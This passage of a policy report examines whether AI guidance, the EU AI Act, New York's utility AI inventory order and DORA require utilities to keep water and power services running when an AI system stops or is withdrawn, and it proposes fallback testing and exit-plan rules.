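Few rules written for AI require a utility to be able to continue its service without the AI. In December 2025, nine security agencies recommended that AI systems stop safely and that services be able to continue without them, but this advice is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it requires only that the AI stop safely, and it may not cover an AI that runs a waterworks. New York's regulator has so far told utilities to report how they use AI.

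### Advice from nine agencies

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart led work on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain joined them. "Operational technology" means computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and breakers.

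The agencies want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Any process that uses AI should be able to go back to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for performance and safety below which a non-AI system takes over. Their emergency procedures should also include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI.

A waterworks might, for example, return dosing to its local controller if the chlorine residual stays below 0.4 mg/L for ten minutes. With half an hour of contact time, that leaves at most 20 minutes to correct the dose or stop the flow. This threshold detects only a bad result, so the works also needs a watchdog that responds when the AI's commands stop. If the provider withdraws the AI while water conditions are stable, the residual may stay normal for hours with neither the AI nor an operator choosing setpoints.

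The agencies call these arrangements "failsafe mechanisms", but a process that continues under simpler control is fail-degraded in the Stolte taxonomy. They also treat traditional automation and manual control as alternatives but don't say when a person would be too slow. At Richmond, only an automatic response could have closed the valves within three minutes.

Some of the advice would also help if access to an AI service were withdrawn. Operators should ask whether a supplier's product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and should keep control over when its AI features are on. CISA and its partners also warn that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments against the customer's interests. They make this point about data, but it also applied to access when the US export-control directive cut off Anthropic's European customers.

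The guidance lets each sector choose its own safe state, on the grounds that each has its own safety procedures. This is sensible, since a power plant and a chlorine pump need different defaults. But a water company that follows every recommendation must still decide for itself whether to shut a doubtful well or keep it running.

### The AI Act's stop button

The AI Act's main safety duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar, and to disregard or reverse its output.

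The Act does not define a safe state, and its wording applies to the AI rather than the plant. Once the AI has stopped, the safety of the waterworks depends on the plant's local controllers, and the AI's supplier may not know how a customer has set them. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, similarly says that halting in a safe state is a different engineering problem from stopping the program.

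Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, suppliers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so they can choose another method.

Even a supplier that chooses a fail-safe plan need not keep the service running. *Recital 75*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let the AI safely interrupt its operation when it meets an anomaly or leaves its set limits. The nine agencies used almost the same term for returning to conventional control, so a utility and its supplier could both promise a "failsafe" and mean different things.

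The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators that a government has designated as critical to take measures to recover from incidents and resume the essential service. It has no specific rule about losing an AI, so an operator could plan thoroughly for floods and sabotage but not for the loss of its AI.

### An AI that runs the service may fall outside the Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses. Its critical infrastructure entry covers AI used as a "safety component" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not include medicine supply, and draft Annex 22, the separate EU text on medicine factories, has no rule for a model becoming unavailable.

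*Recital 55*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description because the computers run without it. Read literally, the recital leaves out the AI systems whose loss would do the most harm, such as one that a waterworks cannot run without because it has replaced the old controllers.

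The definition in Article 3(14) of the Act, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, is wider than the recital's because it also covers components whose failure endangers health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that this can include systems nobody intended as safety equipment. A utility shouldn't rely on the recital alone, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

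The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies AI used in infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that would physically harm people or property. The draft excludes AI that merely optimises cost or efficiency. A supplier that sells its product as a way to save chemicals would therefore have a good argument that the product is not high-risk, even if the works later came to depend on it.

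The focus on physical integrity also fits water badly. At Walkerton, contaminated water killed seven people without damaging the pipes.

The draft's examples point in both directions:

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Adjustment of traffic lights to match the traffic | Yes |
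| Forecast of electricity demand | No |
| Warning to a grid control room of a likely outage | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, with a human supervisor | No |

Traffic lights are the best argument for treating an AI that runs a service as high-risk, since they control the junction as well as protecting people at it. By analogy, an AI that doses chlorine by itself might be high-risk. The last row is evidence against this, because the Commission accepts that wrong imbalance forecasts could affect grid stability but excludes them because the link to harm is indirect. No example in the draft covers an AI that sets chemical doses or decides which power plants run.

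The draft would also count the AI as high-risk only if it is used by an operator that a government has designated as critical. A village waterworks without that status would be outside the rules, however much it relied on the AI.

Another paragraph says the assessment should take into account any backup that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. That gives suppliers a reason to prefer customers who keep their old controllers. But if the backup takes the AI out of the high-risk category, the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply and can't stop the utility from neglecting the backup later. A better rule would make the lighter treatment depend on regular proof that the backup still works.

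These guidelines are still a draft and could change. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

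The duties do not apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some machines, the delay is 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The law firm McCann FitzGerald says in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the substantive duties are otherwise unchanged.

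### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. In its *Order Initiating Proceeding*, quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission warned of hallucinations, cyberattacks, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness". Utilities must also disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks.

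Utilities will have to report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Neither account of the order mentions a requirement to report a fallback. A utility could describe a fallback among its protocols, but it could also list all its AI systems without saying what would happen if they stopped.

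The inventory could still be useful because it covers more than the EU's high-risk category. The order's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so demand forecasts and outage warnings should appear in the inventory. The inventory could also show how many utilities depend on the same provider's model, but only if the commission has the name of each provider as well as the type of model.

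It could add a few questions to the same form about what the AI controls, what takes over if the AI stops, how long the takeover lasts, and when the utility last operated without the AI. The last answer is probably the most revealing, because a date is harder to embellish than a description of a plan.

Like New York, Arizona is looking into this. In March 2026 a member of its utility regulator opened an inquiry, but the inquiry's title refers to using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably" (Arizona Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*, 2026).

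### Exit plans in finance

The EU's financial rules come closer to what a utility would need. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of important technology suppliers. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for any supplier whose service supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or reducing the quality of its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and operations to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan sufficiently.

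The same approach would work for a water company that rents an AI. The company would have to decide how to manage without the supplier before signing the contract, while it could still choose a different product. It would also have to keep its own copy of the records needed to run the plant, such as the setpoints the AI chose in past storms.

A utility adapting DORA's exit plans should assume that it loses access to its AI on the day a government orders the withdrawal, and that no other AI is available. Under DORA, contracts for important functions must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves, but a supplier that has to obey a government order within hours can't do that. A bank can also plan to move to another supplier, but a utility's second AI could be withdrawn along with the first.

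DORA covers sudden failures separately. Firms need continuity plans for their computer systems and must test them at least once a year.

| Instrument | Must the AI stop safely? | Must the service continue? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes | No, backup plans are optional | From 2 December 2027 for infrastructure |
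| New York's order | Reporting only | Reporting only | Binding |
| DORA, for financial firms | No specific rule for AI | Yes | Binding since January 2025 |

### Cost, vagueness and testing

Utilities could object that keeping a second way of running the plant costs too much, and for small utilities this is a serious problem. The old controllers, drills and extra crew in the previous section's example cost $150,000 a year, which is $3 per customer for a utility with 50,000 customers but $150 for one with 1,000. A small plant has fewer pumps and should need a cheaper fallback, but its cost per customer would probably still be higher.

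Regulators can reduce the burden by matching requirements to the level of risk. DORA has simpler rules for some of the smallest firms, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting the Act's controls to the severity and uncertainty of each risk. But the cost of using AI includes the fallback. If the AI saves a small plant $40,000 a year and a safe fallback costs $60,000, the plant should leave its existing controllers in charge and perhaps use the AI for advice.

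The rules are also vague. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the AI Act does not clearly define the main terms in Article 15. The Commission's draft guidelines class an AI that detects unusual patterns in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it flags the patterns for a human operator to check. A control room could easily use one program for both purposes. The nine agencies admit that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control.

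More detailed guidance is starting to fill the gap. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Robustness guideline* with a chapter on redundancy and backup plans. Some vagueness in the law is also useful, because a law that named one safe state for every service would be wrong for many of them. A regulator can instead specify a result. For example, it might require a waterworks to supply 70% of average demand at normal quality for 14 days with the AI disconnected. These figures are illustrative, but an inspector could check whether a waterworks met such a requirement, and engineers would be free to decide how to meet it.

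The lack of failure testing is harder to excuse. CISA and its partners recommend testing the AI in simulation and on spare equipment before using it in a live plant, but they do not ask operators to rehearse losing it. New York's regulator plans to assess procedures and protocols, but a review of documents might not have exposed Richmond's problem, since the city could have truthfully reported that its filter valves had a battery backup. Aviation regulators expect more. In the earlier example, the manufacturer has to show that a pilot can take over a landing in time.

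Utilities may reasonably object that a test could itself cause an outage. A bank can often rerun payments that failed during a test, but a waterworks can't undo the harm if people drink unsafe water, so it should start with one part of the plant and disconnect more of the AI in each later test. If the regulator requires the utility to report failed tests, it should not fine the utility for failures it reports promptly, because that would give staff a reason to choose easy tests.
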